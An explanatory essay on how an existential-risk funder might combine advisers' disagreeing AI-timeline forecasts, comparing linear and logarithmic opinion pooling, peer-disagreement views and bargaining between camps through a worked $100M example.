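# Disagreement about AI timelines inside a funder: pooling credences or bargaining between camps

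## A funder whose advisers disagree about when advanced AI will arrive

Some philanthropic funders try to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a catastrophe from which civilisation would never recover. Advanced AI is one source of that risk, and what these funders should pay for depends heavily on when advanced AI arrives. Nobody knows the date, and a funder's staff and advisers often disagree about it. The funder can combine the advisers' views into a single forecast and spend its money in whatever way does best under that forecast. Or it can treat the advisers as camps, give each camp a budget and let them strike deals.

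### What a timeline is and why it matters for grants

"Advanced AI" is too vague a term for a forecast. In Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the point at which AI is capable enough to change civilisation, which he calls transformative AI. Examples include AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were bad, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold because most plans need to produce results before it, and plans that mature afterwards are likely to face severe disruption.

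A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. People usually quote only the median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not, which doesn't show how widely their probability is spread. Ord's median is 2038, but his 80% interval, which excludes the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 3 to 100 years away. He puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five.

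A grant to test the models companies are about to release, or to build safeguards a laboratory could adopt within months, is useful if transformative AI arrives in 2028. If it arrives in 2045, much of that work will concern systems that nobody runs any more. Training doctoral students is more useful if AI arrives in 2045 than if it arrives in 2028. Ord's essay for Forethought lists other work that has its effect only after a number of years, including founding a research field, building an organisation and writing a book. He reckons a book needs about five years to have a real effect. His example of a field is AI governance, which the researcher Allan Dafoe was trying to found ten years ago and which now has hundreds of practitioners. Funders call this kind of work field-building.

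Biosecurity (protection against natural and engineered pandemics) and saving also tend to do better on long timelines, though for other reasons. A disease-detection network lowers the risk a little every year, so its total value depends on how many years it runs before AI changes the situation. Savings earn a return and let the funder make better-informed grants later, provided that grants still matter by then. This division is rough, since some biosecurity projects, such as those against AI-assisted weapons, could be urgent on any adviser's timeline.

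### How far apart forecasters stood in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has one of the shortest detailed timelines published. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the author who expected the Superhuman AI Researcher soonest, had given that milestone only even odds of arriving before 2029.

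The main reason for the change was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and had spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Other people changed their forecasts in the same weeks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

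Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave one of the clearest recent statements of a longer view in a conversation with Kokotajlo on 27 November, hosted by Patel (2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). His median for full automation was 2040. Erdil doubts there will be what the two of them call a software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which better AI systems use a fixed stock of computing power and data more and more efficiently to do AI research, until perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. He thinks the evidence supports only a 10–20% chance of this over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

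Tadepalli (2026) pointed out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's report does little to settle that point. The report is about automating AI research, whereas people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every other field. If that step depends on slowly collecting data outside AI research, faster research at Anthropic is no reason to expect it soon. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has a related doubt, though he attaches no date to it. He thinks that even when AI can do every task people know how to specify, humans will still do the hard-to-formalise work in between, and their pace will limit progress.

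Some forecasts give later dates, but they now look less credible. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before the autumn's evidence came in. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most.

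Some of this spread comes from people timing different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several that people call timelines, including the arrival of a given capability, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and a visible takeover by AI. But forecasts also differ for the same event. When Patel asked Erdil and Kokotajlo how likely it was that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029, Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. Forecasts by Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, and Ord can be compared almost as closely. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. Ord, whose threshold also includes the ability to take over, gave a one in five chance within five years, although he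 wrote before the autumn.

A funder cannot use these numbers unadjusted, because Christiano's figure and the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 both assume that nobody slows development, and a funder has to plan for the possibility that somebody will. Mowshowitz concludes from the uncertainty that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

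### Agents that trade, or beliefs with probabilities

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, faced a similar problem in 2018, when it was working out how to divide its money between worldviews. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky had defined a worldview in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) as "a set of highly debatable (and perhaps impossible to evaluate) beliefs" that favours a certain kind of giving. People with one worldview judge grants by their effect on the long-run future of civilisation. People with another care about human lives over a shorter period, and people with a third also care about animals.

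Open Philanthropy considered two ways to model the worldviews. One was to treat them as agents that have fundamentally different goals and can trade and make agreements with one another. The other was to treat them as empirical beliefs, give each a probability, and choose the spending plan with the highest expected value. It leaned towards separate pots of money, partly because it saw no agreed way to convert one worldview's measure of good into another's.

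A funder whose advisers disagree about AI timelines can approach the dispute in two ways. One works with probabilities and starts by pooling the advisers' credences, which means combining them into one distribution by a formula. The funder then picks the best plan under that distribution. The other treats the camps as agents and starts by giving each a share of the money to direct by its own beliefs. Each camp can offer the other a deal when both would gain.

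A timeline dispute is mainly about facts, while worldviews also include values and methods. If one adviser thinks a chicken's welfare counts for 1% of a human's and another thinks it counts for nothing, they could agree on every fact about chickens and still disagree about a grant. But if one adviser expects transformative AI in 2028 and another expects it in 2045, they may want the same outcome, and would make the same grants if they knew the date. By the start of 2031, they will also have a fair idea of whether the earlier date was right.

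This makes probabilities look like a more natural tool for timelines than for animals. But the dispute is also about method, since people with identical data can differ over how far to trust a trend. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate recent trends in AI research, while Erdil thinks the evidence for the feedback loop is too weak to justify high credence. Ord also warns in an essay for Forethought that these thresholds are so vague that people may struggle to say in which year AI crossed one, even after it has happened.

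### Two camps and $100M

An invented funder makes the choice concrete. It has $100M to spend and two camps of advisers, and it trusts both camps equally. Everyone means the same thing by transformative AI. The short camp expects it soon and the long camp expects it much later, with these credences:

| Transformative AI arrives | Short camp | Long camp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By the end of 2030 | 80% | 10% |
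| 2031–2040 | 10% | 10% |
| After 2040 (or never) | 10% | 80% |

These camps disagree more than Erdil and Kokotajlo do. The long camp expects advanced AI later than Erdil, who gives a 50% chance that it arrives before 2040. The wide gap makes differences between methods easier to see, but it probably also makes the choice of method look more important than it would be for a funder whose advisers resemble the forecasters above.

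The funder can support two kinds of project: fast projects, which are useful only if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030, and slow projects, which are useful only if it arrives later. Real grants are less clear-cut, since a good safety researcher hired in 2027 is still useful in 2035. In the example, a dollar spent on the right kind of project is also equally valuable whether AI arrives early or late. A funder might reject that. Ord, for instance, sees a case for leaning somewhat further towards early arrival than the probabilities alone warrant, because the world is least prepared for it. The example leaves this out so that the camps disagree only about the date.

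Both kinds of project have diminishing returns, because the first million dollars in a field funds the best work available and each further million funds slightly worse work. Karnofsky guessed that, for causes such as AI risk, once giving had reached tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times the money would accomplish only about twice as much. At that rate, spreading money is worthwhile even when one cause is clearly the best. Suppose one of ten causes is five times as good as each of the others, so that a tenth of the money achieves 5 units of good there and 1 unit in each of the other nine. Spreading the money equally achieves 14 units. Putting it all into the best cause achieves only 10, because ten times the money doubles the 5 units.

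In the example, returns are logarithmic. If the funder spends x million dollars on one kind of project, and AI arrives at a date that suits those projects, the value is ln x, the natural logarithm of x. Each doubling of the money then adds the same value, whether from $5M to $10M or from $40M to $80M. One more million adds roughly 1/x, so it does about eight times as much good on top of $10M as on top of $80M. The curve happens to fit Karnofsky's guess at this scale, because ln 100 is twice ln 10. Because ln x falls without limit as x approaches zero, anyone with the slightest doubt about the date will put some money into both kinds of project, which is an artificial feature of the curve.

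Let p be the credence that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030, and let x be the amount, in millions, that goes to fast projects. The expected value of the plan is

V(x) = p ln x + (1 − p) ln(100 − x).

Expected good is highest when the last dollar adds the same amount in both places, that is, when p/x = (1 − p)/(100 − x). Solving for x gives x = 100p, so under logarithmic returns the best plan splits the money in proportion to the credences. The short camp wants $80M for fast projects and $20M for slow ones, and the long camp wants $10M for fast projects and $90M for slow ones. Only the first row of the table affects the split, because slow projects pay off in both later periods.

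Each camp's preferred split of the money matches its credences only if returns are logarithmic. With constant returns, where every dollar achieves as much as the last, the short camp would put all $100M into fast projects and the long camp would put all of it into slow ones. If ten times the money achieves twice as much at every scale, the splits fall between these two cases, and the short camp would want about $88M for fast projects and the long camp about $4M.

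The same formula shows how much each camp stands to lose if the other's plan is adopted. Using its own credences, the short camp values its plan at 0.8 ln 80 + 0.2 ln 20, or 4.10, and the long camp's plan at 0.8 ln 10 + 0.2 ln 90, or 2.74, a difference of 1.36. Cutting a budget to 26% of its size, with the proportions unchanged, lowers its value by the same amount. The short camp would therefore be as content with $26M spent its own way as with the full $100M spent the long camp's way. For the long camp, the figure is $32M.

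## The case for averaging the advisers' credences

Instead of imposing one camp's plan on the other, the funder can average their credences and choose the best plan under the result.

### Another adviser's credence as evidence

There is a fact about when, if ever, transformative AI will arrive, and an informed person's opinion is evidence about it. Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) has an example that closely fits the funder's situation. Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges of whether a tree is an oak, and each has heard all of the other's arguments. Adam's credence is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. Oliver knows nothing about the tree but must also give a credence. Lewis thinks Oliver should say 0.6, the average, because he has no reason to favour either of them. Over thousands of such disputes, Oliver would make smaller errors by averaging than by leaning towards one side.

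Oliver seems to be ignoring the arguments about leaves and bark. Lewis replies that the two credences already reflect those arguments, since each summarises everything the person thinks is relevant. If Adam took the average and then moved back towards 0.8 because the leaves still look like oak leaves to him, he would be counting the leaves twice.

Averaging also helps more as the number of people grows. In Lewis's simple model, where guesses scatter independently around the truth, the average of ten guesses has about a third of the error of a typical guess. But AI forecasters read the same reports and each other's work, so their errors are probably not independent. If ten forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging would remove only about a quarter of the typical error.

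In the example, the funder trusts the camps equally, so the linear pool (the weighted arithmetic average) gives each a weight of one half. The pooled credence is 45% for arrival by the end of 2030 (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10%), 10% for 2031–2040, and 45% for later dates or never. Other averaging rules can give different figures. With logarithmic returns, a funder using the linear pool would spend $45M on fast projects and $55M on slow ones. Neither camp would have chosen this split, but neither considers it a disaster. Judged by its own credences, the short camp values the split as much as $77M spent the way it prefers, and the long camp values it as much as $75M spent the way it prefers.

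Averaging credences is different from averaging dates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes two friends who work out their share of a restaurant bill and get $43 and $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic, each should give the two answers about equal credence, but neither has any reason to believe $44. Similarly, a funder that averaged the camps' expected dates might aim its grants at the 2030s, even though each camp sees only a 10% chance of AI arriving then.

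### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord argues in his essay for Forethought that lasting disagreement among experts should leave almost everyone with a broad distribution over dates. Someone confident in a narrow range of years has to think it very unlikely that an equally well-informed colleague has judged the question better, but Ord points out that among equals this happens half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge all their evidence and rules of thumb.

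Ord's other reason is that many of the experts have broad distributions themselves. Kokotajlo was prominent in the debate for his short timelines when Ord wrote in March 2026, but his 80% interval for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

Ord suggests that people could do a lot worse than to mix the 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, of when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The simplest mixture is a linear pool of whole distributions, which averages the three probabilities for each year. It keeps both the early dates that Kokotajlo thought likely and the late ones that Erdil did. A funder should ask for new numbers before using it, because by March 2026 Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later and Erdil's earlier. In the autumn Kokotajlo's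 moved earlier again.

A broad distribution makes slow work look better than people with short timelines tend to assume. On Ord's credences, there is only a one in five chance that AI arrives before a new book has had its effect, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. He used to think there was no time to write another one. Suppose an author asks the invented funder to pay for a book that will have its effect just after 2030. The short camp thinks the book keeps 20% of its value, and the long camp thinks it keeps 90%. Averaging their credences gives 55%, so the book beats a project that has its effect immediately if, with no deadline, it would be more than about 1.8 times as good.

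Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain their best option about half the time once they allow for timelines, because the best option is often several times as good as the next. But he also notes that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which favours direct work now, sometimes more strongly than the risk of finishing too late does. A funder that gave more weight to forecasts from the autumn, such as Christiano's, would also discount the book much more heavily.

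### Comparing grants on one scale

With a single distribution, the funder can compare any two grants. A grant that achieves a units of good if AI arrives by the end of 2030, and b units if it arrives later, is worth 0.45a + 0.55b. This is most useful for grants that help in both cases, which the fast and slow projects of the example leave out. Suppose the funder has money for two more grants of equal cost, and could make two of any kind in this table:

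| Grant | Good done if AI arrives by end of 2030 | Good done if later | Value to short camp | Value to long camp | Value under the pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing new models | 10 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Training doctoral students | 0 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Hiring a safety researcher | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If each camp chooses one grant by its own credences, the short camp pays for testing and the long camp pays for students. Together these grants achieve 10 units no matter when AI arrives. A funder using the pooled credences hires two researchers and achieves 14 units, which both camps agree is better. The camps could reach the same result by making a deal, but somebody would have to notice the opportunity and propose it.

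In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) made a related complaint about giving each cause a fixed amount every year. Because opportunities change, fixed budgets imply that the funder values one cause relative to another differently each year, and the funder misses chances to do more for both.

The same thing can happen with timelines. Suppose another million dollars in 2027 would achieve 10 units through fast projects or 2 through slow ones, while in 2028 it would achieve 4 through fast projects or 6 through slow ones. The funder could move a million from slow projects to fast ones in 2027 and a million from fast to slow ones in 2028. It would gain 6 units if AI arrives early and 4 if it arrives late, so every adviser should approve, whatever their timeline.

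Sempere calls fixed budgets "a fairly imperfect approximation" to maximising expected value. He would rather estimate the relative value of projects and move money until the last dollar does the same amount of good everywhere. He accepts that trades between worldviews could also fix the problem, but dislikes that the terms would depend on who negotiates better.

His own proposal needs estimates, and he admits that estimation is still very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-run future, which probably includes most grants to reduce AI risk. He thought a foundation with tens of billions of dollars could develop better estimates for less than $10M, but that sum could be as much as a tenth of the invented funder's money. Averaging the advisers' credences supplies the 0.45 and the 0.55 in the formula, but the funder still has to estimate a and b.

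If returns diminish fast enough, a funder that pools ends up with a mixed portfolio without any bargaining. If they don't diminish at all, the same pooled credence of 45% puts all $100M into slow projects, because 55% is more than 45%. Raising the short camp's weight slightly, to 58%, would then raise the pooled credence to 50.6% and move all $100M to fast projects. With logarithmic returns, the same change moves less than $6M. In the intermediate case, where ten times the money always achieves twice as much, the pool puts about $43M into fast projects. A small funder in a large field may face nearly constant returns, since its own grants hardly use up the good opportunities. Pooling would then lead it to concentrate its money on one kind of project.

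### Should a confident adviser move?

Lewis thinks that Adam and Beatrice should move to 0.6 as well. Philosophers call this the equal weight view. On this view, a disagreeing peer (someone as well placed to judge as you are) gives you as much reason to think you are wrong as your own opinion gives you to think you are right. You also can't dismiss the peer's opinion by appealing to the disputed reasoning. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) argues that if this view were false, you could reasonably conclude that your judgement is better than a peer's simply by noting cases where you disagree. A short-camp adviser would be doing this if she counted every long-camp forecast as a mistake and then cited those mistakes as proof of bad judgement. Cohen's *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* (2013) does let an adviser discount a peer who seems insincere or who is reasoning below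 their usual standard.

According to the steadfast view, an adviser can reasonably keep their credence when a peer disagrees. One of several arguments for it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that people have evidence they can't pass on. An adviser who has worked inside an AI company may have seen confidential work. But advisers in the other camp have private evidence too, perhaps from years of watching businesses struggle to adopt new software. Lewis's test is to make the evidence public where possible and see whether peers change their minds. Another argument is that the same evidence can justify more than one credence. If so, both advisers might be reasonable, but the funder would still have no reason to side with either.

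Some philosophers also argue that people have to rely on their own faculties, and so may give their own opinion extra weight. They accept that the disagreement looks symmetrical to an outsider, such as the funder. So even if every adviser is entitled to keep their own credence, the funder can average the advisers' credences. This is harder to do impartially if the funder's director belongs to one of the camps.

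The philosopher Thomas Kelly raises an objection that is more serious for the funder. He imagines two people whose evidence supports a credence of 0.3. Both misread it, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9, and they then agree on 0.8. Averaging can't correct a mistake that everyone makes, so Kelly thinks the evidence itself should count alongside people's opinions of it. Unlike Oliver, a funder with research staff can examine the evidence, and it probably should. But the staff can misread the evidence too, and a defender of equal weight would treat their conclusion as one more credence to average.

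Equal weights also make sense only if the advisers are equally reliable. Todd's finding that superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress is a reason to give them less weight, and the funder can use it without first deciding whose timeline is right. Choosing weights is harder when the camps disagree about what counts as evidence. An adviser who trusts extrapolated trends will tend to think people who extrapolate trends are the best judges, and the funder may have no neutral way to check.

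Another problem for the equal weight view is that anyone who follows it should doubt it, because philosophers disagree about it. In *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, Christensen (2026) describes a student who believes that people should allow for their own fallibility, until more expert students persuade her that doing so is probably irrational. She still does it, because she expects her beliefs to be less accurate if she stops. Christensen argues that this can be rational, although he thinks the appeal to accuracy fails as a general defence. The problem matters less to a funder, which can check how accurate averaged forecasts have been without settling what rationality requires.

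### First impressions or adjusted views

Suppose the long-camp adviser accepts the equal weight view and reports 45% instead of 10%, while the short-camp adviser still reports 80%. The funder averages the two, gets 62.5%, and puts $62.5M into fast projects instead of $45M. It has counted the short camp's opinion twice, and the long camp has lost $17.5M because its adviser had already moved toward the other's view. If both advisers had moved to 45%, or if neither had moved, the average would have been 45%.

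Lewis therefore separates a person's credence "by my lights" from their credence after allowing for what their peers think. He recommends reporting the first, because it is more useful to anyone who wants to average. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference page *Independent impression* traces the idea to a blog comment from 2008. The economist Robin Hanson suggested calling it a first impression. An independent impression can take into account arguments the person heard from others and found convincing, but not the bare fact that others believe something.

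Published forecasts often mix the forecaster's own view with an allowance for people who disagree. *My AI Opinions*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives some probability to dates after 2045, partly to leave room for smart people who disagree, such as the AI as a Normal Technology team, which includes Narayanan. A funder that averaged this forecast with one from the team would count the team's doubts twice.

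Advisers may also have taken their numbers from the same few people. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that everyone was treating everyone else's timelines as independent when they all came from perhaps ten people. Clarke and McCaffary (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reported an October 2022 survey that asked 91 forum users whose views they relied on most. Respondents most often named themselves and Cotra, each at least twice as often as any other answer. The respondents were volunteers, may have differed in what they counted as deferring rather than thinking for themselves, and may now rely on other people.

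This could change the invented funder's spending a good deal. Suppose it has five advisers. One reaches a credence of 80% independently, and the other four say 10% because they all trust the same analyst. A simple average gives 24%, so $24M goes to fast projects. If the funder counts the analyst only once, the average is 45%. The right figure is probably in between, because the fact that four people trust the analyst is some evidence that the analyst is good.

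The funder can ask each adviser to write down a first impression, an adjusted view and the names of anyone they relied on, before they see one another's answers. It should average the first impressions, then ask again after the advisers have exchanged evidence, because some will have good reasons to change their minds. If an adviser moves from 10% to 20% after reading METR's report, the funder should use the 20%. If the adviser moved only because most of the others gave higher numbers, it should keep using the 10%.

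## How linear and logarithmic averaging differ

Once the funder has its advisers' initial credences, it has to choose a formula for averaging them. The linear pool gave 45% for arrival by the end of 2030. The main alternative, the logarithmic pool, gives a lower figure from the same two credences, and the difference is sometimes large enough to redirect the whole budget.

### The two formulas

Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, surveyed ways of combining expert opinions forty years ago, and people who study the subject still disagree about which is best. Let S(d) be the short camp's credence that transformative AI arrives in period d, L(d) the long camp's credence, and w the short camp's weight, a number between 0 and 1. The linear pool is

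P(d) = w S(d) + (1 − w) L(d).

The logarithmic pool multiplies the credences instead of adding them, and uses the weights as powers:

P(d) = S(d)ʷ L(d)¹⁻ʷ / T.

T is the sum of S(d)ʷ L(d)¹⁻ʷ over all the periods. Without the division by T, the pooled credences would usually add up to less than 1. Each additional adviser adds a term to the linear formula and a factor to the logarithmic one, and the weights always add up to 1.

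For a yes-or-no question, the logarithmic pool is easier to work out from odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The short camp's 80% is odds of 4, and the long camp's 10% is odds of 1/9. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of 4 × 1/9, or 2/3, and that is a probability of 40%. Forecasters often call this averaging the log odds.

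A linear pool would also give 40% if the short camp had a weight of 43% instead of 50%. On a yes-or-no question, a funder that switches to the logarithmic pool therefore gives extra weight to the camp closer to certainty, here the long camp.

### Grouping the dates

The 40% comes from treating all dates after 2030 as one period. If the funder keeps the three periods it started with, the logarithmic pool gives 42.5%:

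| Transformative AI arrives | Short camp | Long camp | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool, three periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the end of 2030 | 80% | 10% | 45% | 42.5% |
| 2031–2040 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| After 2040 (or never) | 10% | 80% | 45% | 42.5% |

The oddest figure is the 15% for 2031–2040, since both camps give that period a 10% chance. For each of the other periods, the geometric mean is about 28%, far below the linear average of 45%, because the geometric mean of two numbers with a fixed average falls as they move apart. The three geometric means add up to only 67%, so dividing them by their total, T, raises each by half, and the geometric mean for 2031–2040 goes from 10% to 15%.

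Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), distinguish strong unanimity, which requires the pool to keep any probability that everyone shares, from weak unanimity, which requires this only when everyone agrees on every probability. The linear pool satisfies both, but the logarithmic pool satisfies only the weak form. In their example, two forecasters both give a 50% chance of no rain but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light, and the logarithmic pool gives a 52% chance of no rain.

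Suppose someone offers the funder a bet that costs $1.2M and pays $10M if AI arrives in 2031–2040. Both camps would refuse, since each thinks the bet is worth $1M. Under the three-period logarithmic pool it is worth $1.5M, so a funder that followed the pool would take it, even though both camps would expect it to lose $200,000. The same problem can arise with grants. Both camps would rather fund a project that achieves 12 units of good whenever AI arrives than one that achieves 100 units if AI arrives in 2031–2040 and nothing otherwise, but the pool favors the second project.

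This can't happen with the linear pool. A plan's expected value under the linear pool is the weighted average of its expected values to the advisers, so a plan that every adviser prefers also wins under the pool. This links linear pooling to bargaining. Elkin and Pettigrew give a similar result for accuracy. If a group's credences are not a linear pool with some set of weights, there are other credences that every member expects to be more accurate. In the example, each camp expects a squared error of 0.585 from the linear pool and 0.589 from the three-period logarithmic pool. The squared error is the sum, over the periods, of the squared gap between the credence and the truth, which is 1 for the period when AI arrives and 0 for the rest. Both camps therefore prefer the linear pool, but the difference hardly matters.

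The 40% became 42.5% because the camps disagree about how the later dates divide. When the later dates are one period, the camps give them 20% and 90%, and the geometric mean is 42%. When they are split into two periods, the geometric means are 10% and 28%, which add up to 38%, so the later dates get a smaller share of the pool. An adviser who wanted more money for fast projects could get it by asking for a more detailed table of the later dates. A long-camp adviser could respond by splitting the early period. Suppose the short camp gives 60% to arrival by the end of 2028 and 20% to 2029–2030, while the long camp gives 2% and 8%. With four periods, the logarithmic pool gives early arrival 38%.

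Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, call a rule eventwise independent if the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities people give it. Under such a rule, nobody can change the result by adding or removing other events. They also set out a theorem from the early 1980s showing that, when there are at least three possible outcomes, linear pools are the only eventwise independent rules that return the shared distribution when everyone agrees.

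The drawback of linear averaging is that each adviser must have the same weight for every event. A funder might want to trust the short camp more about the next few years and the long camp more about the distant future. But if it gave the short camp weights of 70%, 50% and 30% for the three periods, the linear averages would be 59%, 10% and 59%, which add up to 128%.

Supporters of the logarithmic pool can reply that the funder should pool the most detailed outcomes and add up the results afterwards, which is how Dietrich and List define the rule. If the funder pooled timelines year by year, for example, the result would no longer depend on how a summary table groups the years. But someone would still have to decide how finely to divide the outcomes, since each year could be split further by which company gets there first. Further division is harmless only when the camps agree about the relative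 chances of the pieces.

With logarithmic returns, the pooling method and the number of periods have little effect on the allocation. Fast projects get $45M under the linear pool, $40M under the two-period logarithmic pool and $42.5M under the three-period one. With constant returns, these choices can change where all the money goes. Suppose an early success is worth 1.4 times a late one, perhaps because, as Ord suggests, the world is least prepared for early arrival. The funder then puts all its money into fast projects if its credence in early arrival, p, satisfies 1.4p > 1 − p, which means p is above 41.7%. Under the linear pool, all $100M goes to fast projects. Under the logarithmic pool, it all goes to slow projects with two periods, fast ones with three, and slow ones again with four. The funder would find it hard to justify these reversals to a grantee, because only the number of periods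 changed.

### Evidence that arrives before or after the average

The logarithmic pool handles new evidence better. Suppose every adviser considers a new report three times as likely if AI arrives by the end of 2030 as if it arrives later. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating on evidence, everyone's odds triple. The short camp's odds go from 4 to 12, a credence of 92%, and the long camp's go from 1/9 to 1/3, a credence of 25%. The linear average of the new credences is 59%. But if the funder had averaged first and then updated its own 45% on the report, it would have reached 71%. With logarithmic returns, how the funder allocates $12M depends on whether the advisers give their numbers before or after reading the report.

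The two-period logarithmic pool gives 67% in either order. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Dietrich and List point out that, without it, someone could influence the group's opinion by choosing when to release information.

Elkin and Pettigrew are less worried. They imagine two equally good judges of horses, one who thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday's race and one who thinks it very unlikely. Once both learn that Sugar won, it seems natural to give the first judge more weight. Howard Raiffa proved that the linear pool gives the same answer whether the funder averages before or after updating on the evidence, provided it scales each adviser's weight by the probability they gave to that evidence. In the example of the two camps, the short camp considered the report about twice as likely as the long camp did, so its weight rises from 50% to 68%,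 and the new average is 71%. A funder that uses the linear pool should therefore change the weights as predictions come true or fail. If it keeps the weights equal and asks the camps again, it loses some of what the report showed.

The logarithmic pool's advantage is also smaller than it looks. When the funder pools only dates, updating before pooling gives the same result as updating afterward only if the advisers agree on how strong the evidence is. In disputes about timelines they often disagree about that, as the reactions to METR's report showed.

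Another problem with the linear pool is that it can link events that every adviser considers independent. Suppose the short camp gives a 60% chance that a law on AI testing passes, the long camp gives 20%, and both think its passage is independent of when AI arrives. The linear pool gives the law a 40% chance overall, but 56% if AI arrives early. This is somewhat reasonable, because early arrival would suggest that the short camp is the better judge. Dietrich and List note that logarithmic pools can also fail to preserve independence, and they doubt that a pool should preserve accidental independence.

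### Confident forecasts

Most people who come to prefer the logarithmic pool do so because it gives confident forecasts more influence. Neyman and Roughgarden, in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, imagine one expert who gives an outcome a 0.1% chance and another who gives it 50%. The linear pool is about 25% and the logarithmic pool about 3%. They assume that both experts are calibrated, so that, for example, events they give a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. A calibrated expert needs very strong evidence to go as low as 0.1%, whereas the expert at 50% has offered no evidence either way, so 3% seems more sensible than 25%.

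They also give an example with three outcomes. One expert has nearly ruled out the first, the other has nearly ruled out the second, and each splits the remaining probability equally between the other two. The logarithmic pool gives the third outcome about 95%, while the linear pool gives it 50%. A funder could be in this position if one adviser had strong evidence against arrival by 2030 and another had strong evidence against arrival in 2031–2040.

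But this also makes the logarithmic pool fragile. Suppose the short camp stays at 80% while the long camp lowers its credence in early arrival from 10% to 1%, and then to 0.1%. The linear pool falls from 45% to about 40%. The two-period logarithmic pool falls from 40% to 17% and then to 6%. With logarithmic returns, fast projects lose $34M because one camp became more confident, and an adviser who said 0% would veto them. That might be right if the long camp is calibrated, but few AI forecasters have a record showing they can tell 1% from 0.1%.

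The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* questions whether an extreme probability is a sign of strong evidence. For example, one expert might think a coin is fair and so give every sequence of 20 tosses the same probability, about one in a million, while another gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. Only the second expert claims to know something remarkable. Similarly, an adviser who gives a tiny probability to AI arriving in March 2031 may know nothing special about that month.

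The post's other main objection is that averaging log odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Three experts consider three outcomes, only one of which will happen. Each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging the log odds for each outcome separately gives each one 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. A commenter suggested rescaling the numbers to add up to 100%, which is what dividing by T does. The post's author objected that the probability of one outcome would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the others, which is the same problem the funder had with its table.

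Two further comments on the post show that the credences alone don't determine which pooling method is better. If nine people give a lottery ticket one chance in 100 million of winning and a tenth person gives it one in ten, the linear average is one in a hundred, which is absurd. The logarithmic pool gives about one in 20 million. But suppose the ten are estimating whether you will catch a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine reason from the length of the sequence that a match is extremely unlikely. The tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The ten credences could be the same as for the lottery ticket, but here the tenth person's is the most trustworthy.

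Each pool also has a guarantee relative to picking one adviser at random and believing them. Elkin and Pettigrew show that the linear pool's squared error is always lower than the random pick's average squared error, unless everyone agrees, and that no other rule guarantees this. Neyman and Roughgarden instead use the log score, the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. By that measure, the logarithmic pool guarantees the largest improvement over the random pick.

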